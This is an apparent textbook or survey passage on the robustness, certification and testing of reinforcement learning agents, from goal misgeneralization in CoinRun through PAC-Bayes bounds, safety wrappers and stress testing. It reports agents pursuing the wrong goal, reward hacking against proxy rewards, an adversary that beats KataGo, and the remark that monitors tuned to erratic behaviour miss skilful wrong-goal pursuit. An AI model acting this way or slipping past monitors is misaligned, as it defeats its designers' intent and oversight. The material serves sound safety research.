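An agent that meets new conditions may also keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward and is normally at the far right of the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that agents given enough training levels and time learn to play nearly optimally on all its levels.

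Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels with the coin at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they usually ignored the coin. The reward function correctly specified getting the coin as the goal, but during training, going to the right had always earned the same reward.

The agents sometimes collected the coin by accident, so a raw success rate would understate the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

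To find out what the agents had learned to seek, Langosco and colleagues let them walk through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. PPO's value network, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

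Three further experiments produced similar failures:

- In a maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.
- Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
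- In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal from one that has simply lost its skill by comparing how well two models explain the agent's path. One model describes agents that head for some goal, and the other describes arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent. For an agent that got stuck after its starting position changed, the probability was only 7%. This calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. The distinction still matters in practice, because a runtime monitor that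 looks for clumsy or erratic behaviour would probably miss an agent that is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

More varied training helped. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. An agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 2% of its return in training, yet this small loss changed what most agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to find them anywhere in the level. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese had varied over quite a large area. The amount of variation needed therefore depends on the task, and these experiments give no formula for it.

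### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a new opponent is also a change in conditions. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can easily beat the second program.

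The adversary's most successful strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Strong players, including copies of KataGo, rarely play into such positions, so self-play provided little practice at handling them. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

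A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and replacing KataGo's network with one of a different type. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all the defended versions, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy.

A program's win rate against ordinary opponents is an average over the positions those opponents create. An attacker chooses positions that are difficult for the program, so even an excellent average does not limit how often the program will lose to the attacker.

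### Learned controllers under disturbance

Software services and machines face changing conditions, though usually not an opponent looking for weaknesses. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studied reinforcement learning for *service orchestration*, which means deciding how many copies of a cloud service to run, where to run them and how to share computing power between jobs. Companies rarely use learned controllers for this, and a common explanation is that the controllers cope badly with late measurements and changing workloads.

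Khilji and colleagues tested three influential methods. DeepRM allocates resources to jobs, Decima schedules jobs made up of dependent stages, and a method by Rossi and colleagues adjusts the number and size of service copies. They subjected each method to three disturbances:

- measurements that arrived late, by 10 seconds in the case of Rossi's method
- a workload with more very large jobs or very long processing times
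- small deliberate changes to the learned controller's input, while the conventional controller still saw the true state.

This gave nine combinations. For each, the researchers recorded in advance that they expected the learned controller to do worse than the conventional controller supplied with its code. Seven of the nine predictions were wrong. The two correct ones were for Rossi's method, which did worse than its conventional controller even without any disturbance.

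Khilji and colleagues found that many of these comparisons were poor tests of whether learned controllers are robust. When measurements were late, the simple controller supplied with Rossi's method swung back and forth between the minimum and maximum number of copies. They therefore repeated the tests with an equivalent of the standard controller in Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration system. That controller waits before it reduces capacity. The table shows how much lower Rossi's method scored than each rival on the method's own cost measure, where lower is better. Negative numbers mean that Rossi's method did worse.

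| Condition | Supplied controller | Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Late measurements | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Longer processing times | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Altered input | −91.0 | −36.8 |

When measurements arrived late, the learned method had a large advantage over the Kubernetes-style controller, but almost all of it came from the controller's weak performance. The remaining advantage disappeared under several other reasonable controller settings.

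The results for the other two methods were also hard to interpret. DeepRM's rival did nothing in 68.6% of steps because of how the test delayed its decisions, and delaying them differently reduced DeepRM's advantage by 63%. Decima did better than a stronger rival in every condition, but when the delay was a quarter of the main setting, it lost to the weaker rival in 24 of 30 runs. Altering the input changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states but hardly affected its lead. Khilji and colleagues tested whether this was because many actions were equally good and found no evidence that it was.

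The study includes only three methods, and one of them, Rossi's, isn't deep RL because it uses a table instead of a neural network. Rossi's method also keeps learning while it operates. When measurements were late, it beat the supplied controller by 965 units with learning switched on but lost by 234 with learning switched off. An agent that can continue to learn may cope with a change that makes a fixed policy fail. Khilji and colleagues conclude that the available comparisons can't establish whether learned controllers withstand real operating conditions.

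*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compares four learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and TD-MPC2, with a classical controller, LQI, which calculates the best response from a linear model of the system. The systems to be controlled were a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and the altitude of a small drone. All five controllers had the same objective, a weighted sum of errors and control effort.

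LQI followed its target most accurately on the two masses, even with added noise and disturbances, but all four learned controllers were more accurate than LQI on the underwater vehicle. On the two masses, LQI had a *gain margin* of about 11, meaning that the system's response could increase by a factor of about 11 before control became unstable. The learned controllers had gain margins of only 1.2 to 1.4, so they would tolerate much smaller errors in the modeled response.

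In the hardest test, the underwater vehicle had to make a larger turn despite limits on its rudder, dynamics missing from the model, noise and a sudden disturbance. LQI began to oscillate without limit. The learned controllers, which hadn't trained under these conditions, overshot the target by 20% to 58% but remained stable. LQI failed partly because of *windup*, in which a controller keeps accumulating error while the rudder is already at its limit. Engineers have standard ways to prevent windup, and Agyei and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that learned controllers are better than classical ones designed for robustness.

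The comparison favours each side in some ways. The main results use the best of five training runs for each learned controller, and the researchers didn't tune LQI separately for each system. They conclude that deep RL does not perform much better than simple classical control on standard control tasks.

### From simulation to hardware

The drone test also measured how well the controllers transferred from simulation to a real drone. Agyei and colleagues trained them on a simple model of vertical motion, then had a 27-gram drone climb to 0.5 metres, rise to 1 metre and return to 0.5. All five controllers completed the task. The table gives each controller's result in simulation, then on the real drone.

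| Controller | Time to rise (seconds) | Overshoot | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 0.23 → 0.30 | 17% → 30% | 0.83 → 1.60 |
| DDPG | 0.20 → 0.64 | 33% → 29% | 1.18 → 2.06 |
| TD3 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 38% → 22% | 1.20 → 1.80 |
| PPO | 0.30 → 0.60 | 50% → 24% | 2.32 → 2.00 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 43% → 23% | 1.52 → 2.30 |

The learned controllers took two to four times as long to rise on the real drone as in simulation, but they overshot less, and PPO's squared error fell. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, although controlling altitude alone is much easier than controlling a drone's full motion.

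Harder tasks usually require more varied training. *Domain randomisation* varies simulation properties such as friction, mass or surface texture between episodes, so that a policy has to work across the whole range. In 2018 OpenAI used it to train a policy, entirely in simulation, that could turn a block with a physical robot hand. Policies trained without the variation did far worse on the physical hand. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that learned controllers increasingly work on real robots and can outperform controllers designed by engineers.

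Domain randomisation works partly because it gives different training returns to policies that would otherwise score the same. If the goal is on the left in half of the corridor's episodes, "always go right" earns an average of 0.5 and "go towards the goal" earns 1. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that randomisation also helps because an agent that can't observe the current friction or mass has to act well under uncertainty during training, as it will have to do later in an unfamiliar environment.

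In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested how far this approach extends by varying the physical properties of six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. They trained some agents with properties drawn at random from a fixed range, then tested them within that range (*interpolation*) and on more extreme values outside it (*extrapolation*). Agents trained with PPO and A2C interpolated fairly well but extrapolated less well.

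Packer and colleagues also tried two methods designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains on the episodes in which the agent does worst, and RL² uses a network with memory so that the agent can adapt to each environment as it acts. Overall, ordinary PPO and A2C generalised better than either. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that the best policy generally needs memory, because Packer and colleagues found RL² difficult to train, and a better policy may exist even if the available algorithms can't find it.

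Training that covers a wide range of values for each property may still miss some combinations of them. Suppose ten properties of a real robot vary independently, and each has a 90% chance of lying within its training range. The chance that all ten do is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Widening the ranges would help, but a policy that must work across wider ranges may perform less well under ordinary conditions.

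Randomisation also varies only what the simulation includes. Khilji and colleagues point out that public orchestration simulators leave out competition between programs for shared hardware, short bursts of traffic and irregular delays, which can dominate performance in real systems. Randomising the simulator's existing settings will not produce these effects. Theory can bound how much return a policy will lose on the real system if the simulator's total error is known, but nobody knows how much of that error comes from effects that were never modelled.

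## Can an agent's performance be bounded before it is deployed?

An agent's performance is much easier to bound once training has stopped, because a frozen policy follows the same rule in every episode. If each test episode starts from a fresh random draw of the operating conditions, the results are independent samples from the same distribution, and the failure rate can be bounded without assumptions about the number of states, the horizon or the network.

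### The rule of three

The earlier inference from 300 clean tests to a failure rate below 1% is one case of a general rule. Suppose a frozen policy fails in a share p of episodes. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

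If an agent completes n test episodes without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure, or nearly six years of testing at one episode a minute. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 episodes gives a bound of 1.6% instead of 1%.

The rule assumes that the laboratory picked the policy before seeing the test results. If it tests 20 policies that each fail in 1% of episodes, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will pass 300 tests in a row. The laboratory can avoid this by choosing a policy on one set of episodes and testing only that policy on a fresh set. Otherwise, it has to divide the 5% error allowance among all K candidates. Certifying a 1% failure rate then takes about 100 ln(20K) episodes without a failure, which is 600 for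 20 policies and 1,700 for a million.

Training also selects a policy from many candidates. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, for which the same formula requires about 2.2 billion clean episodes. Reusing training data as evidence therefore requires a better way to account for this selection.

The assumption most likely to fail first in deployment is that future episodes resemble the tests. An opponent that looks for weaknesses, like the one that beat KataGo, violates this assumption immediately.

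### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, bound how well a robot will do in new environments by using only the environments it trained on. An "environment" here is anything outside the robot, such as a layout of obstacles or an object to grasp. The method has three steps:

1. Before seeing any data, the designer assigns a probability to every possible policy. This distribution is the *prior*, P₀.
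2. The designer collects N training environments, which must be independent samples from the same unknown distribution as future ones.
3. Training produces a new distribution over policies, the *posterior*, P. The deployed robot draws its policy from P.

If the cost in each environment lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

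The *KL divergence* measures how far training has moved probability away from the prior. With an equal prior on 50 policies, settling on one of them gives a divergence of ln 50, or about 3.9. For δ = 0.01, the square-root term in the bound is then 0.24 with 100 training environments and 0.03 with 10,000. Spreading probability over several good policies gives a smaller divergence. Even a large network can have a useful bound if its posterior stays close to the prior.

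Majumdar and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of this formula for their reported results. Each guarantee in the table holds with 99% probability.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
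| Ground robot, continuous range of policies | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Robot arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | 90% |

These bounds are close enough to the measured results to be useful. If a policy collided in 88 of 1,000 new environments, that test would certify a success rate of about 89%. The PAC-Bayes guarantee of 87.9% is almost as good, and it needs no environments beyond those used for training. The grasping policy was a neural network, although only its last three layers learned from the task. Including the bound's penalty in training also helped, since the same network trained without it succeeded on only 78% of new objects.

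The drone result is weaker evidence. Majumdar and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and flew the real drone only 20 times. It succeeded 18 times, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%. The theorem also doesn't cover the difference between the simulation and the real drone.

The assumption that new environments come from the training distribution is usually the first to fail. Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to cases where the distribution shifts by a limited amount, measured by the KL divergence between the two distributions. In one test, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimetres larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was 91.8%. But the designer has to set the limit on the shift in advance.

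### Certificates for a single environment

The basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and Steier notes that typical RL settings violate both. Within an episode, each step depends on the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, allow for this through the *mixing time* τ, roughly the number of steps before an agent's starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. For T long episodes with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the true discounted return can fall below the measured one by at most

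$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\left(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 episodes, γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 10, δ = 0.05 and a mixing time of 100, this margin is 8.2 on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

Earlier bounds of this kind needed an amount of data proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99, so they were vacuous in practice. The new bound grows only with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. But it isn't always much better than the simpler approach of treating each whole episode as one independent sample and applying the formula from the previous section, which gives a margin of 9.3 in the same example.

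Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into SAC and tested it on four simulated robots. The certificates tightened as training went on, and on HalfCheetah they became informative within 100,000 steps. The modified algorithm performed about as well as ordinary SAC.

The weak point is the mixing time, which is unknown and has to be estimated from data. In the example above, a mixing time of 1 gives a margin of 0.8 and a mixing time of 1,000 gives 26. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly rewards stop being correlated, and they take the largest of several estimates because one that is too low gives the certificate too small a margin. Every estimate from short recordings could still be too low if a robot walks steadily for a long time before slipping into a different gait.

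### Evaluation from logged data

Sometimes even running 300 test episodes is too dangerous. A hospital can't try an unproven treatment policy on patients to see how often it fails, but it has records of earlier treatment. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records, produced by a *behaviour policy* μ, to estimate the return of a different *target policy* π.

The classic method is *importance sampling*. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by the weight

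$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is large if the target policy is more likely than the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions. In the three-cell corridor, suppose the records come from random play and the target policy always goes right. One record in eight goes right three times and gets a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. All others get a weight of 0. The average is 1/8 × 8 = 1, which is correct.

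In the 20-cell corridor, only about one record in a million has the right actions, and its weight is about a million. The estimate is still correct on average, but a hospital with, say, 10,000 records would almost certainly get an estimate of 0 for a policy whose true return is 1.

The weights can have high variance even when the policies are similar. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses one of them 60% of the time, the average squared weight grows by only 4% per step. After 100 steps it is about 50, so 10,000 recorded episodes carry roughly as much information as 200 episodes of the target policy. After 200 steps it is about 2,550. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the horizon.

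*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting individual steps by how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there. Suppose an episode consists of 20 two-choice questions and the answers don't affect which questions come next. Among 1,000 records of random answers, the chance that any record matches the target policy on all 20 questions is about 0.1%. But about 500 records match it on each question, so an analyst can estimate the score for each question and add up the results.

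*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares the methods for environments small enough to represent in a table. With n records, the squared error of ordinary importance sampling can grow exponentially with T and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The best methods reduce this error to about T²τₛτₐ/n, where τₛ is the largest ratio between the two policies' chances of visiting a state and τₐ is the largest ratio between their chances of taking an action. In the quiz, τₛ is 1 and τₐ is 2. In the 20-cell corridor, τₛ is 524,288 because random play almost never reaches the last cell, so the best methods can't help.

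For large environments, Yin and colleagues describe *fitted Q-evaluation*, which estimates the target policy's Q-function by working backwards from the last step. Its guarantee requires a version of the completeness assumption, which is hard to check for neural networks. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that newer weighting schemes don't always reduce variance when episodes have a fixed length.

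Coverage is usually the first assumption to fail. People want to evaluate a new policy because it acts differently from the old one, but the records contain the least information about the actions on which the two policies differ. If the old policy never took an action, reweighting the records cannot recover what would have happened.

### The simulation lemma

An operator can also test a policy in a simulator, provided that the simulator is close enough to reality. The *simulation lemma* limits the resulting error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in the following form. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε_T in *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences. Then for every policy and starting state, the real value V and the simulated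 value V̂ satisfy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, ε_T = 0.01 and exact rewards, the simulator sends at most 0.5% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. The simulation lemma still allows a value error of up to 49.5, when the highest possible value is 100.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof, which adds a full new error at every step even after the simulation and reality have already parted. With ε_T = 0.1, the lemma allows an error of 495 on the same scale of 100. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share of probability on which the two still agree, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. They obtain

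$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

which gives 33.1 for ε_T = 0.01 and 83.2 for ε_T = 0.1.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because one pair of environments reaches it exactly. In the first, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the second, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling permanently into a state that gives a reward of 0, so a single error loses all future reward. Real systems often recover. If a robot got back on course within 10 steps of each deviation, the total loss would be at most about 0.005 × 10 × 100 = 5.

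The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states the policy may never visit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the average error in the data instead, but adds a penalty for the difference between the tested policy and the one that collected the data. If a policy is chosen because it performs best in the simulator, it can be worse in reality than the true optimum by up to twice the value error, or 66 out of 100 in the example even with the tight bound.

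In deployment, the stated limit on the simulator's error fails before anything else does, because it can't account for effects that nobody modelled.

### Shields, backups and verification

Engineers can also put the guarantee outside the network. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, review several ways to do so:

- A *shield* rejects or replaces any action that would break a formal safety rule. In the corridor, a shield could forbid going left from cell 1, where the exit is.
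- The *Simplex architecture* passes control from the learned policy to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts that the system will become unsafe.
- A *predictive safety filter* uses a model to adjust the proposed action so that future states stay within set limits.

The proof concerns the shield or the backup, so it holds whatever the network proposes, even if training went badly. The proof usually depends on a model of the system, and this model fails first. For example, a filter whose model assumes still air can approve a manoeuvre that sends a drone into a wall on a windy day.

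*Formal verification* instead proves a property of the network's output for every input in a range. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that outputs the larger of 0 and 2x − 1 must output between 0 and 0.2. A verifier passes such ranges through the network layer by layer. The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. For example, subtracting the ranges of two copies of this unit gives −0.2 to 0.2, although the difference between their outputs is always 0. Tools such as α,β-CROWN tighten the ranges by splitting the problem into cases.

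Such a proof covers one decision by the network. Extending it to a whole episode requires a model of how the environment responds, so the extended proof, like the safety filter, depends on having an accurate model.

### A wrapper that inherits a guarantee

Malaniya and colleagues' own method, CALF-Wrapper, aims to guarantee that a system reaches a goal region and stays near it. It combines a learned policy, that policy's value network and a *fallback policy* that is known to reach the goal but may do so inefficiently. At every step outside the goal region, the wrapper works as follows:

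1. It computes the value network's estimate for the present state.
2. If the estimate beats the best value recorded so far by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the wrapper updates the record.
3. Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with a probability that the designer sets. It can start as high as 1, but it must shrink towards 0 over time.
4. In all remaining cases, the fallback policy acts.

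The main theorem has two central assumptions. The value estimates must have an upper limit, which the designer can impose by clipping them. The fallback policy must also have a probability of at least 1 − ε of eventually reaching the goal from every starting state. Under these assumptions, the wrapped system also reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof is short. Each time the record rises, it rises by at least ν, and it can't exceed the upper limit, so it rises only finitely often. The probabilities in step 3 have a finite sum, so the learned policy also acts by chance only finitely often. From some point on, the fallback policy acts alone, and it can reach the goal from wherever the learned policy has left the system.

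This argument doesn't require an accurate value network. When Malaniya and colleagues added random noise of up to 200 times ν to the network's estimates in a cautious mode, the system still reached the goal in every trial, although returns fell in two of the four environments.

However, "eventually" may mean after the episode ends. In the pendulum task, ν is 0.0155 and the upper limit is 0. If the first estimate were −100, the record could rise about 6,450 times, but an episode has only 200 steps. A second theorem bounds the time to reach the goal if the fallback policy approaches it at a known rate and the value network meets further conditions. For its experiments, the paper reports success rates but not these time bounds.

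Those experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each setting. The table compares the fallback policy with two wrapper settings, which are meant to randomly let the learned policy act in at least 10% or 70% of steps. It uses well-trained policies and gives the average return, then the share of trials that ended in the goal region.

| Task | Fallback alone | Wrapper, 10% | Wrapper, 70% |
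|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (92%) |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −440 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −522 (100%) |
| Treasure-collecting robot | −30 (100%) | 33 (100%) | 34 (6%) |

The 10% setting clearly improves on the fallback policy and had no failures in 100 trials, although by the rule of three, this only bounds the failure rate at about 3%. On the pendulum, the learned policy alone reached the goal in 77% of trials. The treasure-collecting robot shows that the theorem guarantees little within an episode, since the 70% setting earned a high return but reached the goal in only 6 of 100 trials.

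The theorem doesn't limit how low the return can fall either. With a poorly trained policy, the 10% setting still brought the underwater vehicle to its goal every time, but its average return was −1,889, almost three times as bad as the fallback policy's. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that do guarantee such a limit. In the survey, an algorithm is *robust* if its cost stays within a fixed multiple of the best possible cost, however bad the predictions it relies on.

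Malaniya and colleagues state that their wrapper doesn't prevent collisions or other safety violations. Adding a shield wouldn't automatically guarantee both safety and goal-reaching, because the shield might block the fallback policy's only route to the goal. Zhao and colleagues make the more general point that combining components with separate guarantees doesn't automatically preserve those guarantees.

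The fallback policy's guarantee is likely to fail first. Engineers typically prove it for a model of the machine and a normal range of states, but for the wrapper to work, it must hold in every state that a badly trained policy might lead to.

### When the reward is only a proxy

All of these bounds concern the stated reward, cost or goal, so a traffic controller could be certified to raise average speed and still make commutes longer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies how much a stated reward, the *proxy*, can guarantee about the true reward the designer has in mind.

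One definition of *reward hacking* starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed meets this condition because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal traffic. Reward hacking occurs if a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

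Let G̃ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and G its gain in true reward. Each is an average per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is 0 if they behave identically. If the new policy visits only situations that make up half of the base policy's experience, and visits them in the same relative proportions as the base policy, χ² is 1. If those situations make up a tenth of the base policy's experience, χ² is 9.

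The formula follows from splitting the proxy into a part that varies with the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy, and the new policy can exploit it only to the extent that its behaviour differs from the base policy's.

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.8, then with χ² = 1 the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. With χ² = 9, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 1.25 standard deviations. A high proxy score is therefore much less reassuring if the agent got it by doing something unusual.

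The result also suggests training an agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the same weight for the penalty. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found that optimising the proxy alone reduced the true reward below the base policy's, while adding penalties of this type allowed it to improve on the base policy's. They estimated the divergence with another neural network, so the guarantee holds for the trained agents only as far as that estimate is accurate.

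The correlation r is the hardest quantity to establish. Measuring it requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but designers use a proxy because they cannot specify the true reward for every situation. Even a correct r applies only to the base policy's behaviour. If the new policy does something that the base policy never did, χ² is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

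## Can failures be found or flagged in advance?

Under the 3/n rule, ruling out rare failures takes an enormous number of random tests. Engineers can find such failures much sooner by searching for the situations that cause them. This search has to happen before release, but a monitor can raise an alarm while the agent is running, ideally early enough for a person or backup controller to take over.

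### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After almost 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took.

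With so few falls, a network can't learn to predict them from the finished agent's behaviour. But the agent fell often early in training, and the training log records where each of those episodes started. Uesato and colleagues used the log as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training.
2. They drew many starting positions at random and used the network to estimate the finished agent's chance of falling from each.
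3. They ran the agent only from the position with the highest estimate, then repeated the process with a new draw until the agent fell.

Testing guided by a failure predictor found a fall by the humanoid after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. For an agent trained to drive a simulated car, it found a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The time savings were smaller, 61-fold for the humanoid and 27-fold for the car, because the predictor also had to be trained.

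The same predictor can help estimate how often an agent fails. Suppose 1% of tracks have sharp bends, and a car crashes on a tenth of those and nowhere else. In 1,000 random tests, it crashes once on average. If half of the tests use tracks with sharp bends, it crashes about 50 times. Those tracks are 50 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of one in 1,000. This is importance sampling again, applied to starting conditions instead of actions. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 14 times fewer episodes for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid than with random testing.

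The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by rerunning three finished agents in the situations recorded in their training logs. Roughly 60% of the recorded failures in a parking task and a humanoid task, and almost 40% in a driving task, no longer occurred. The finished agents also failed in hundreds of situations where an earlier version had succeeded. Old failures are therefore useful clues, but replaying only those failures will miss new ones.

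DreamTest trains a world model on the log and uses it to predict how an episode will unfold from a new starting situation. All three agents learned by reinforcement learning. Each search method proposed 50 tests, and Xu and colleagues counted the failures that weren't already in the log. The table also gives the number of failures that 50 random tests would be expected to find if those tests resemble the logged situations.

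| Task | Finished agent's failure rate | Expected from random tests | Best rival predictor | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 3.3 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | 12.8% | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

Chance could plausibly explain DreamTest's lead over its best rival on the humanoid task, but not on the other two. Searching helps most where failures are rare. On the driving task, the best rival did barely better than expected from random testing. Even DreamTest mostly proposed tests that the agents passed, between 57% and 76% of them.

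A search for failures can also start from what people know about a task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that concentrating on situations expected to be difficult cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. It argues that well-trained agents earn high rewards in almost every situation, so low reward gives a search little guidance.

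### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on what happens during an episode and not only on how it starts. *Adaptive stress testing* treats the search for these failures as a reinforcement learning problem. The searcher controls disturbances such as gusts of wind or other drivers' movements. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. It also earns a bonus if the system fails, and otherwise receives a penalty that grows with the system's distance from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the reward favors the most likely route to a failure. For example, a failure caused by three gusts that each have a 1 in 10 chance (1 in 1,000 together) would score higher than one caused by a single gust with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

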